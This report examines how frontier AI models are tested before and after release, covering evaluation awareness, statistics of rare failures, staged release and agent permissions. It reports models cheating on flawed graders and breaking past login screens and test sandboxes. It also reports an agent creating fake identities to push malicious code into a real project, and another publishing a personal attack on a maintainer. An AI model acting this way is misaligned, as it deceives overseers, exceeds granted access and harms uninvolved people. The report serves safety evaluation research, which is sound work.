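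peralice called this quick experiment on a single task very tentative, and real testers would not announce themselves so plainly. But if the result holds up, it affects how to read the model's other scores. On the wider benchmark the task came from, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. peralice then gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, and it cheated there too. From these and other runs, peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 seems to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

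### Why recognition matters most for alignment

Success at a difficult task is hard to fake unless the model has already seen the answers. A model that finds a serious flaw in a well-defended program has the ability to do so, whether or not it believes it is being tested. Recognising a capability test can make a dangerous model look safe only if the model deliberately does badly. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models can sometimes do this when prompted to, but had no evidence by December 2025 that they did it spontaneously.

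Anthropic used a grader model to look for signs of deliberate failure in 800 transcripts from its tests of Mythos 5.1's dangerous capabilities, and none scored above 1 out of 10. This is some reassurance, but a grader can judge only what the model writes, and OpenAI's tests of Astra showed that a model can leave a lot out of its written reasoning. Testers can also train the model further on the task, which should make it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose, or look for results that fall suspiciously below those of earlier models.

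Alignment evaluations test what a model would choose to do, but a well-meaning model and a calculating one would both behave well if they knew someone was watching. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. Testers would see harmful behaviour in 5.7% of cases if the model recognised 43% of the tests, but in only 0.5% if it recognised 95%. The measured rate would be more than ten times lower, although the model would be no safer for its users.

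The example assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test, which is probably too optimistic. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, notes that the clear cases of recognition in the model's written reasoning came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, such as one where it learned that a misaligned AI had stolen it, and from scenarios that hinted at a test. Testers need extreme scenarios to study the behaviour that could cause a catastrophe, so their evidence about that behaviour may be the least reliable.

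More realistic tests would help. Anthropic starts some of its simulated sessions from real work by its own staff, but only sparingly, because a few real cases cover a narrow range of situations and a transcript from one model looks unfamiliar to another. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing across many kinds of setting and studying the model's internal workings, so that the evidence would not rest on behaviour alone. cheema suggests aiming instead for a model that behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic already asks this of Claude in its published principles. A developer could check for it with the kind of before-and-after comparison described above and publish the difference. Closer monitoring once a model is in use is only a partial substitute, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports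 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in AISI's tests.

### Too little time and access

Outside testers often have to judge a model in a couple of weeks. Before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR, the independent evaluator, 10 business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. METR ran three tests of the model's ability to do AI research. The model did impressively in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model on similar tasks. The model fell short of experts in an open-ended research project and in judging conceptual arguments.

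METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The conclusion is plausible, but 10 business days is little time to watch a model attempt even one such project. METR relied mainly on other evidence, including its knowledge of earlier models and information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also said that its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. Such an outside assessment adds expert judgement but is only partly independent of the company.

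AISI, too, ran out of time with Astra that month. The time testers need is also growing. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government notice about AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, says that AISI's experts took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours for a model of the next generation, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some bypass. A tester with only one hour would have broken the older model but might have found nothing wrong with the newer one. As safeguards improve, a test of fixed length that finds no bypass is therefore weaker evidence that none exists.

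The strength of the safety evidence also depends on how long the developer's own staff have used the model. Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment evidence for Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than its evidence for Mythos 5 in the August risk report, because staff had used the newer model less.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for testing before release, including a minimum for outside researchers and auditors. A fixed number of days would be a crude rule, since a team with deep access can learn more in a week than one with basic API access can in a month. But it would stop a developer from cutting tests short when a competitor launches a product. Agreements that give outside evaluators continuing access could relieve some of the time pressure by letting them start well before launch.

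### Harms nobody thought to test

While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's staff noticed that some exercises rewarded the model for getting past a login screen when nobody had given it a password. They built a test for this behaviour and ran it on all the company's production models. Every model guessed at login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious tampering in about 20% of them. Some of these models were already on the market, so the behaviour had apparently gone unnoticed in earlier assessments.

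Weak elicitation was part of the cause. Anthropic had checked the exercises using older models that were not capable enough to find the loopholes, and it had not rechecked older exercises after improving its methods. A full review found that about half of its computer-use exercises encouraged or allowed cheating. Anthropic removed them from future training until it could fix them. It has since found that weaker models can discover more of these loopholes with much more computing power and better instructions.

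Other surprises have come from mistakes in the tests. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that no model could solve it. The model it was testing tried so persistently to cheat that it acted on the open internet, outside AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage and leaked no information, but nobody had planned to test for this. In another case, an outside tester working with Anthropic found that, in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had read files outside the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. A smaller set of trials could easily have missed such a rare event. The tester then searched its earlier records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model had not hidden its actions or changed anything outside the test.

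Part of the difficulty is that a list of tests reflects what its writers could imagine. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for frontier models. Anthropic's main behavioural audit runs about 4,100 sessions per model, based on some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios, and the company still writes that "full coverage is impossible". It names seven weak spots:

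- scenarios that unfold differently from real use;
- flaws in the simulated computers that may give the test away;
- very long tasks;
- several models working together;
- languages other than English;
- subtle changes in behaviour after a user has got around the safety rules;
- tasks that a model cannot complete without breaking out of its environment.

Once testers know about a problem, they can measure it. Anthropic has added scenarios with impossible tasks, in which Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to try to reach outside its environment. Exploratory testing by people with different backgrounds can reveal more such problems before release. Others will appear only in use, so developers need to monitor models after release to find them.

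### Decisions that tests have changed

Despite these weaknesses, testing has changed what developers release. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but at first did not release to the public. Mowshowitz explained in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have given attackers previously unknown security flaws in nearly all the world's important software, including every major operating system and browser. He knew of only one earlier model that a developer had initially withheld in this way, OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI had acted out of general caution about what GPT-2 might do, and the model turned out to be harmless, whereas Anthropic had evidence of a specific ability in Mythos Preview.

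Later tests also affected how Anthropic released its next models. Fable 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in the company's cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic set its filters to leave a wider safety margin, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. It gave direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it had vetted.

These decisions relied on tests that found dangerous capabilities. The weaknesses described above cast little doubt on such a result, because a model that has found real security flaws can find them, however little time the testers had. A developer that skipped testing would have missed the danger. There is much less reason to rely on a test that finds nothing dangerous, particularly in an alignment evaluation, and Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

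Acting on bad results can also make later tests less informative. After finding the problem with login screens, Anthropic added exercises to discourage that kind of behaviour. This may teach the model to respect restrictions in general, or only to behave well in situations that resemble the exercises. In the worst version of this problem, a developer deliberately trains a model to pass an outside audit. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during official tests. They recommended that developers and auditors keep some tests private and limit their overlap with the training tasks.

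## How does the scale of deployment change the risk?

The more widely a developer offers a model, the more harm it could cause despite a clean test result. A failure that happens once in a million conversations will almost certainly not show up in a test of a thousand, but it will happen about a thousand times a day in a service that handles a billion conversations daily.

### Users, copies and applications

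Shevlane and colleagues asked three questions about scale: how many people use the model, how many times a day it runs or how many copies run at once, and how many applications other companies build on it. These numbers tend to grow together, but they add to risk in different ways.

More users means more people with harmful aims, like the 300 would-be attackers among 30 million users in the earlier example, and more situations that no tester thought of. The number of users can also change quickly. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, so an assessment based on February's audience would have missed growth of about a third.

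The more calls a model handles, the more often a rare failure will occur in total. Running many copies at once adds to the risk because they share the same weights. A request that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too, whereas human clerks have different habits and make different mistakes. An attacker who finds a weakness can therefore use it everywhere on the same day, though the developer can also fix it everywhere at once if it still controls the weights. Errors may also spread between copies when one agent's output becomes another's input. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists harmful interactions with other systems and models among the risks that may exist only outside the test setting. Such interactions are hard to study in advance, and Anthropic counts several models working together among the weak spots of its main behavioural audit.

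When businesses build applications on a model, it is used in more varied conditions. OpenAI's platform has 2 million business customers, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*. A business can give the model its own instructions, data and tools, in combinations that OpenAI may never have tested. Applications also make a model harder to withdraw, because the companies that build them may come to depend on it.

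### What a clean test rules out

Statisticians have a simple rule for tests that find nothing. Suppose a model fails at some unknown rate p, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

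After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the model handles 100 million calls a day, that could mean up to 100,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million trials without a failure.

A hundred million calls is a modest figure for a large provider. OpenAI (2025) reported that its API handled 6 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. Even if the average call used 10,000 tokens, that would be more than 800 million calls a day.

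The same arithmetic applies to an attacker's repeated attempts. If a model complies with a forbidden request once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Most public safety tests have far fewer than 3,000 trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in 100 requests has a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure. The chance is 59% for a model that fails once in 1,000 and 95% for one that fails once in 10,000. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones.

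These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Test writers produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request tends to refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If prompts come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the test is equivalent to one with about 29% as many independent prompts. The 3,000 trials above would then count as roughly 880, and the limit would rise to about 340,000 failures a day. Similarly, if an expert sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, they count as one trial of an attack.

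The rule also assumes that the test inputs resemble real ones. A clean result on one mix of requests sets no limit on the failure rate for a different mix. When Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Some difference is to be expected, because the queries came from ordinary use and the tests are meant to imitate attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The assumption also fails if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even if the prompts are realistic.

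Developers can also try to learn more from each trial. Kaur imagines an attack procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If it doesn't work in one attempt on a new model, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in an ordinary test for a one-in-1,000 failure. But measuring those two percentages requires a reference model already known to be unsafe, and few developers publish such figures.

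### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

Counting the failures in a test leaves out information, because some queries that got safe answers came closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used these differences to forecast risks in deployments far larger than the test. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model would give a harmful answer to it, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. A query that the model refused in the test might still have an elicitation probability of 1%.

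The method then looks only at the riskiest queries:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with the risk.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to find the score that one query in 100,000, or one in a million, would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

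The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate, for example, the worst flood in a century from shorter records. The invented figures below illustrate this with a test of 1,000 queries, where each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
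| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

Even the riskiest query in the test would look almost harmless, but a deployment of 100,000 queries would probably include one that elicits harmful output about a fifth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give a model, and forecast how likely the worst of these was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action. Those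 forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average, although the model was only answering multiple-choice questions.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a release decision, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. The largest deployments in the experiments were far smaller than commercial ones. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, but real attackers change their requests in response to what the model does.

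The forecast can fail even when the test and deployment queries come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, randomly divided real user prompts marked as toxic into a small test set and a larger deployment set, then forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that this can happen if the risk rises faster than a straight line among the rarest prompts, or if the deployment contains a kind of prompt too rare to have appeared in the test. No forecasting method can fix the second problem if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line, which cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.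 The idea is odd but sensible, though it is far from proven for frontier models.

Other researchers have found ways to measure rare failures with fewer samples than brute force requires. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe model, then correcting for how much less likely the real model is to produce them. With 500 samples, this method can estimate the chance of a harmful answer even when that chance is around one in 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a second model by repeatedly shifting effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. With both methods, the tester still has to supply the right queries.

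OpenAI takes its queries from past ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from these conversations, cut each one off before a reply, and had a new model write the reply. An automated grader counted the bad replies to predict how common they would be after release, and the researchers later ran the same count on real traffic to check the forecast. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, compared with nearly all of those from traditional tests.

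OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It helped mainly where behaviour did change substantially, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 such categories. It also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, predicting 1.7 of every 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live service, which they may be able to fix.

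OpenAI says that the method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million calls a day, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times daily.

### Staged release

No test before release covers the rarest failures, so developers often widen access in steps. Limiting access at each step reduces the damage from an unforeseen failure while developers gather evidence that the next step is safe.

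The 3/n rule shows why the size of each increase in deployment matters. Suppose a model has handled 10,000 conversations without a serious failure. Its failure rate is then probably below 3 in 10,000, so the developer should expect at most 30 failures in a next stage of 100,000 conversations. If that stage also has no serious failures, the limit for the next million conversations is again about 30. Going straight from 10,000 conversations to 100 million would raise the limit to 30,000. This reasoning holds only if the developer notices the failures and later users behave like earlier ones. Even a limit of 30 is too high if a single failure could be catastrophic.

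The best-known early example of a staged release is OpenAI's GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It published larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI couldn't take back a version once it had published the weights, whereas a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw access later.

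Anthropic's releases in 2026 followed a looser sequence. The company withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, later offered its Fable models to the public, and by September had slightly relaxed those models' cybersecurity limits. Successive models differed in what users could do with them as well as in how many people had access.

The main objection to staged release is that a small release can't reveal harms that appear only at a large scale. O'Brien and colleagues mention slow effects, such as job losses that leave critical industries more vulnerable, and new methods of misuse that take time to develop. Early users may also differ from later ones. A criminal has little reason to study a model that only a few thousand people can use, but that changes once it runs inside thousands of companies. By then, withdrawing the model would disrupt those companies.

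O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined case. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the number of requests that customers can make each hour. The old limit had stopped autonomous agents after a few minutes, so the change suddenly makes them practical. Agents come into wide use, and someone deploys them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The earlier safety record was genuine, but it didn't cover agents that could run for longer than a few minutes.

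Staged release still helps with such harms if the developer moves slowly enough to see them and can still roll back. In the imagined case, the company restores the old limit for most customers while it investigates. But limiting requests works best against harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation, and much less well against a dangerous biological design, where one answer may be enough. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the model's outputs to guard against that kind of harm.

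### Generality and global planning

Two of the other deployment variables are closely related to scale. One is generality, meaning whether one model serves every application or the developer trains a narrower version for each. A version that only answers questions about tax forms receives a smaller range of requests, so testers can cover it better, and any flaw from its extra training affects only that product. But versions built from the same model may share its original flaws, and each needs its own tests.

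Global planning is a model's ability to see many users' conversations at once and make plans across them. A million copies that each see one conversation can repeat the same mistake, but they can't easily coordinate. A misaligned model that sees all the conversations could spread a harmful plan across thousands of them, so that each looked harmless on its own. A monitor that checks conversations one at a time would miss the plan, and the 3/n rule wouldn't apply because the conversations would no longer be independent trials. The simplest protection is to confine the model to one user at a time, though that rules out useful work such as spotting fraud that targets many customers.

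## How do autonomy and tool use change the risk?

A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. An agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools, can cause harm directly. It can delete the wrong file or send a message that no one has checked, and then base later actions on the mistake. To judge that risk, an assessor needs to know how long the agent can work unsupervised and what it can access in that time.

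### Autonomy and tools are separate settings

Shevlane and colleagues listed autonomy and tool use among their deployment variables. Autonomy covers whether a system takes actions or only gives answers, how long its chains of actions run, and whether it can define new types of action. The last point matters because testers can only test actions they know about, and an agent that writes its own programs can do things nobody listed in advance. Tool use covers what the system can reach, such as the web, payment services or robotic hardware.

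A system can have powerful tools and little autonomy, or the reverse. An office assistant might have access to a company's email, bank account and customer records but ask permission before every action. A research agent might run for days with only a library of papers to read and a folder to write in. The assistant could do more damage in a single step, while the research agent could go wrong for longer before anyone noticed. The AISI study *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) draws the same distinction, with autonomy depending on how someone configures a system and tools determining which actions it can take.

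Risk and autonomy also differ in real use. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated agents' actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6.

Combining tools can create risks that none of them poses alone. An agent that reads the open web may come across a prompt injection, which is text that someone has planted to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. If the agent can only read and summarise, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it can also send money, the attacker may get it to send money to them.

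A list of tools can also understate what an agent can access. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated connection, through a web browser if it has the login details, or by running code if it has the right access key. An assessor who checks only that the dedicated connection is off could miss the other two routes.

### How small risks add up over a long task

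Rare failures add up over the steps of one task just as they do over many users' conversations. Suppose that each step an agent takes has a 0.01% chance of being harmful. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in n steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

If an agent has a 0.01% chance of causing harm at each step, independent of the other steps, its chance of causing harm at least once is about 0.1% over 10 steps, 1% over 100, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. An agent that looks very safe in short tests could therefore cause harm in most of its longest tasks.

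The steps of a real task are not independent, though. One bad decision often leads to several more, as when an agent makes a false claim and then has to defend it. If harmful actions always came in groups of five, the average number per task would stay the same, but only about 2% of 1,000-step tasks would contain any, and those tasks would go more badly wrong. The rate of harmful actions may also change during a task, falling if the agent checks its work and corrects mistakes, or rising if the agent runs out of legitimate approaches and tries others. If it rises, a rate measured on short, easy tasks would be too low for long, hard ones.

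### What permissions and approvals change

The people who set up an agent can lower these figures by narrowing its permissions, so that some harmful actions are impossible, or by requiring a person to approve actions before the agent takes them. The table shows how much each measure would help in the example above, using invented success rates.

| Safeguard | Chance of harm per step | Chance of harm over 1,000 steps |
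|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Permissions that rule out 80% of harmful actions | 0.002% | 2.0% |
| A person approves every step and catches 90% of harmful actions | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| A person approves every step but catches only 10% | 0.009% | 8.6% |

The last row shows how much approval, which otherwise looks like the best safeguard, depends on the person's attention. At ten seconds each, 1,000 requests would take nearly three hours to read, and almost all of them would be harmless. Someone who has approved 400 harmless requests in a row is unlikely to study the next one closely, and the risk would then be almost as high as with no safeguard.

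Making actions reversible avoids part of this problem by limiting the damage from mistakes, though it doesn't make them less likely. If the permissions in the table reduce the chance of harm to 2%, and backups or delays allow someone to undo nine out of ten of the remaining harmful actions, the chance of lasting harm is 0.2%. A person then needs to approve only the irreversible steps, and if they catch 90% of the harmful ones, the chance of lasting harm falls to 0.02%. In its study, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a 1,000-step task would produce eight approval requests, few enough for a person to read.

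The weak point of this design is that someone has to sort the actions correctly. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall a confidential file that an agent has posted online. Someone also has to notice a mistake in time to undo it. General-purpose tools make the sorting harder. As Stein points out, the risks of a tool for transferring cryptocurrency are clear, but a browser can download either a file the agent needs or malware. A permission system based only on the tool's name must either allow both downloads or request approval for both. Stein suggests that future systems could consider the context of each request, and that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions such as large transfers.

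The best evidence on how people handle approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. Anthropic found that newer users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, and argues that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

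That argument is plausible, but the data support only part of it. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the figures don't show how many, or how carefully users read the requests they approved. Programmers can also check an agent's work by running it, while a legal document or a medical decision is harder to check. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

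The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but it gives little protection when the agent is confident and wrong.

### A proposed scale of autonomy

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose five levels of autonomy:

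- **Level 0:** the system only responds to direct prompts.
- **Level 1:** it uses tools within a single turn, with human confirmation.
- **Level 2:** it carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints.
- **Level 3:** it works for extended periods with delegated authority over external actions.
- **Level 4:** it can acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify its own deployment.

The scale is part of a larger scheme for deciding who may use which AI systems. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the strictest of three tiers, where only vetted organisations have access and the provider keeps full logs. This applies even if its capabilities alone would place it in the middle tier, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction.

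A shared scale would make it easier to compare products, but this one combines autonomy with tools and permissions. A research agent that runs for days but can only read papers doesn't fit any level well. Creating sub-agents is enough to reach level 4, yet coding agents already do this to split up ordinary work. The levels also describe how a product is configured, not the model inside it. A user can move Claude Code up the scale by turning off approvals, so an assessor would have to judge both the product's default level and the highest level it allows.

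### How people use agents

Stein tracked public software collections for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. The study covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. When 14 human experts each checked 100 tools, they agreed with these labels 81% of the time.

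Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or computer, grew from 41% to 50%, and 94% of these downloads were of tools that could act. Agents are therefore gaining the ability to act mostly in the settings that are hardest to control. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations, but finance was an exception. The number of packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

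Downloads are a rough measure of use. They record installations, some of which may be short trials. Stein counts each download as a use of every tool in the package, and had download data for only about a fifth of the packages. Private tools and many of the connections built into commercial products don't appear. The trend towards action is probably more reliable than any single percentage, since it was even steeper among tools from registered companies, where the share rose from 21% to 71%.

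Anthropic measured what agents do once they have such tools. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic suggests that users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. If so, a deployed model can become more autonomous without any change to the model itself, and an assessment based on how people used it at launch will go out of date.

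Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) made through its API. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. The figures for human involvement are likely too high, because Claude sometimes saw it where there was none. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible actions, which is about 8,000 in this sample alone.

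Other companies' customers also seem to have been cautious. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents limited them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. But all this evidence dates from early 2026 or earlier, and more capable agents have since come into use.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, it connected the agents to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

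In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that their failure had depended on human vigilance.

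Mythos 5 used access that AISI had given it for downloading software, and did not break out of its test environment. No one had told it to deceive anyone. AISI had also not told it to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training. The difficulty of the task probably contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible to the agent within the rules. But agents also acted outside the permitted scope in runs where they had everything they needed, so this can't be the whole explanation.

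AISI could not tell from the original runs how far the agent understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

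This makes it harder to excuse the behaviour as a misunderstanding. If a model can reason its way into treating real people as simulated, its belief that it is in a test doesn't make it safe to run unsupervised. A monitor that reads its reasoning may also accept the bad justification. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day in October, called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

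Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. By contrast, AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than its predecessors.

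### Assessing a model with its permissions

All seven models in the July test had internet access, but they used it differently. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did so in 44 runs, although that is too few to rule out a rate of several per cent. An assessor who looked only at permissions would have given every model the same rating, and one who tested the models on a closed network could not have seen how they treated outsiders.

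The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Internet access had allowed one run to affect later ones, which nobody had planned. A formula that treats each run as independent, like the one for 1,000 independent steps, can't account for this.

AISI cautioned that its test conditions did not reflect how companies offer frontier models to the public. The difference may be smaller for Mythos 5's vetted customers, because the model ships without Fable 5's filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic (2026) describes a milder case outside testing, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, to make him reverse his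 decision to reject its code. The agent needed no special hacking ability, only permission to publish without asking anyone.

An agent's real permissions may differ from what its operators believe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online. Anthropic's first search for such cases missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and the company later searched about 481 million transcripts. In a separate incident, involving Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found a way out of their containment.

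Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that these incidents had different causes but shared one failure. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI had general security monitoring, which raised the alarm, but it was not monitoring the agents as they worked. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was more surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. Where restrictions are practical, they are the stronger protection because they work even if nobody is watching. Monitoring is still necessary for whatever the agent is permitted to do.

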